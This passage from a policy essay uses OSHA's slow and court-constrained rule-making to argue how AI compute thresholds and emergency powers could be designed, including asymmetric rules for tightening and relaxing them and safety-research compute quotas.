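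Officials and experts blamed OSHA's slow standard-setting on additional procedures, changing political priorities and the amount of evidence that courts require. Assessing feasibility adds much of the work, because OSHA has to study every affected industry. Deadlines seem to speed up the process. Nine standards with timetables set by Congress or a court took 55 months on average, although Congress also exempted at least three of them from some of the usual steps.

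The fastest of the 58 standards, the 1989 update, took 15 months. A court threw out its 428 exposure limits in 1992. OSHA had estimated that the update would prevent 683 deaths a year. If that estimate was right and nothing else had changed, the ruling would have led to more than 20,000 deaths by 2026. The true number is probably lower, because exposure to some of the substances fell anyway and several states kept the stricter limits.

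OSHA tried again in 1995 with a shorter list. It picked 60 substances, narrowed them to 20 and then studied seven in detail for several years, but never issued a rule. Most of its limits therefore still date from 1968. The law does not require OSHA to review them, whereas EPA must review its technology-based standards for hazardous air pollutants at least every eight years.

OSHA also has an emergency power, but courts have made it hard to use. It issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or overturned all or part of five of them. In the last case, on asbestos, OSHA calculated that six months of stricter limits would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. The court found these projections too uncertain to prove a "grave danger". OSHA issued no more emergency standards until June 2021, when it adopted one to protect healthcare workers from COVID-19. An AI regulator's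 projections of an unprecedented catastrophe would be even less certain, so a law that gave it emergency powers would have to specify what evidence was enough.

### How fast AI thresholds can change

AI thresholds would become outdated much sooner than chemical limits. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls about 5,000-fold in the 93 months that OSHA takes on average to write a standard. A compute threshold that took as long to write would be nearly useless by the time it took effect. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues that, for this reason, industries where technology changes slowly, such as nuclear power, are probably poor models for AI. It recommends learning from finance, where the people responsible for each kind of risk meet regularly to discuss new threats.

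Existing AI thresholds are much easier to revise than OSHA limits. The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law, and Anthropic revised its policy from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026. But a threshold that is easy to tighten is usually also easy to relax. OSHA must follow the same slow procedure to weaken a limit as to strengthen it, which has protected its stricter standards from hostile administrations. The American compute threshold had no such protection and was revoked.

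A law could let a regulator tighten an AI threshold immediately for a limited period, but require a public record and outside review before anyone relaxed it. Thresholds that were too strict would then last longer, which could be expensive if one started to cover thousands of harmless models. Frequent, regular reviews would limit that cost.

Some rules may need less revision. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by setting the share of computing power that goes to safety research before it knows how well that research will work. If the required share is 10%, the amount of computing power for safety research grows with the company's total, while a threshold in FLOP stays fixed. Gan's result holds only if safety research does not also make models more capable, but safety and capabilities research are hard to separate in practice. A company could meet its quota with work it would have done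 anyway to improve its products.
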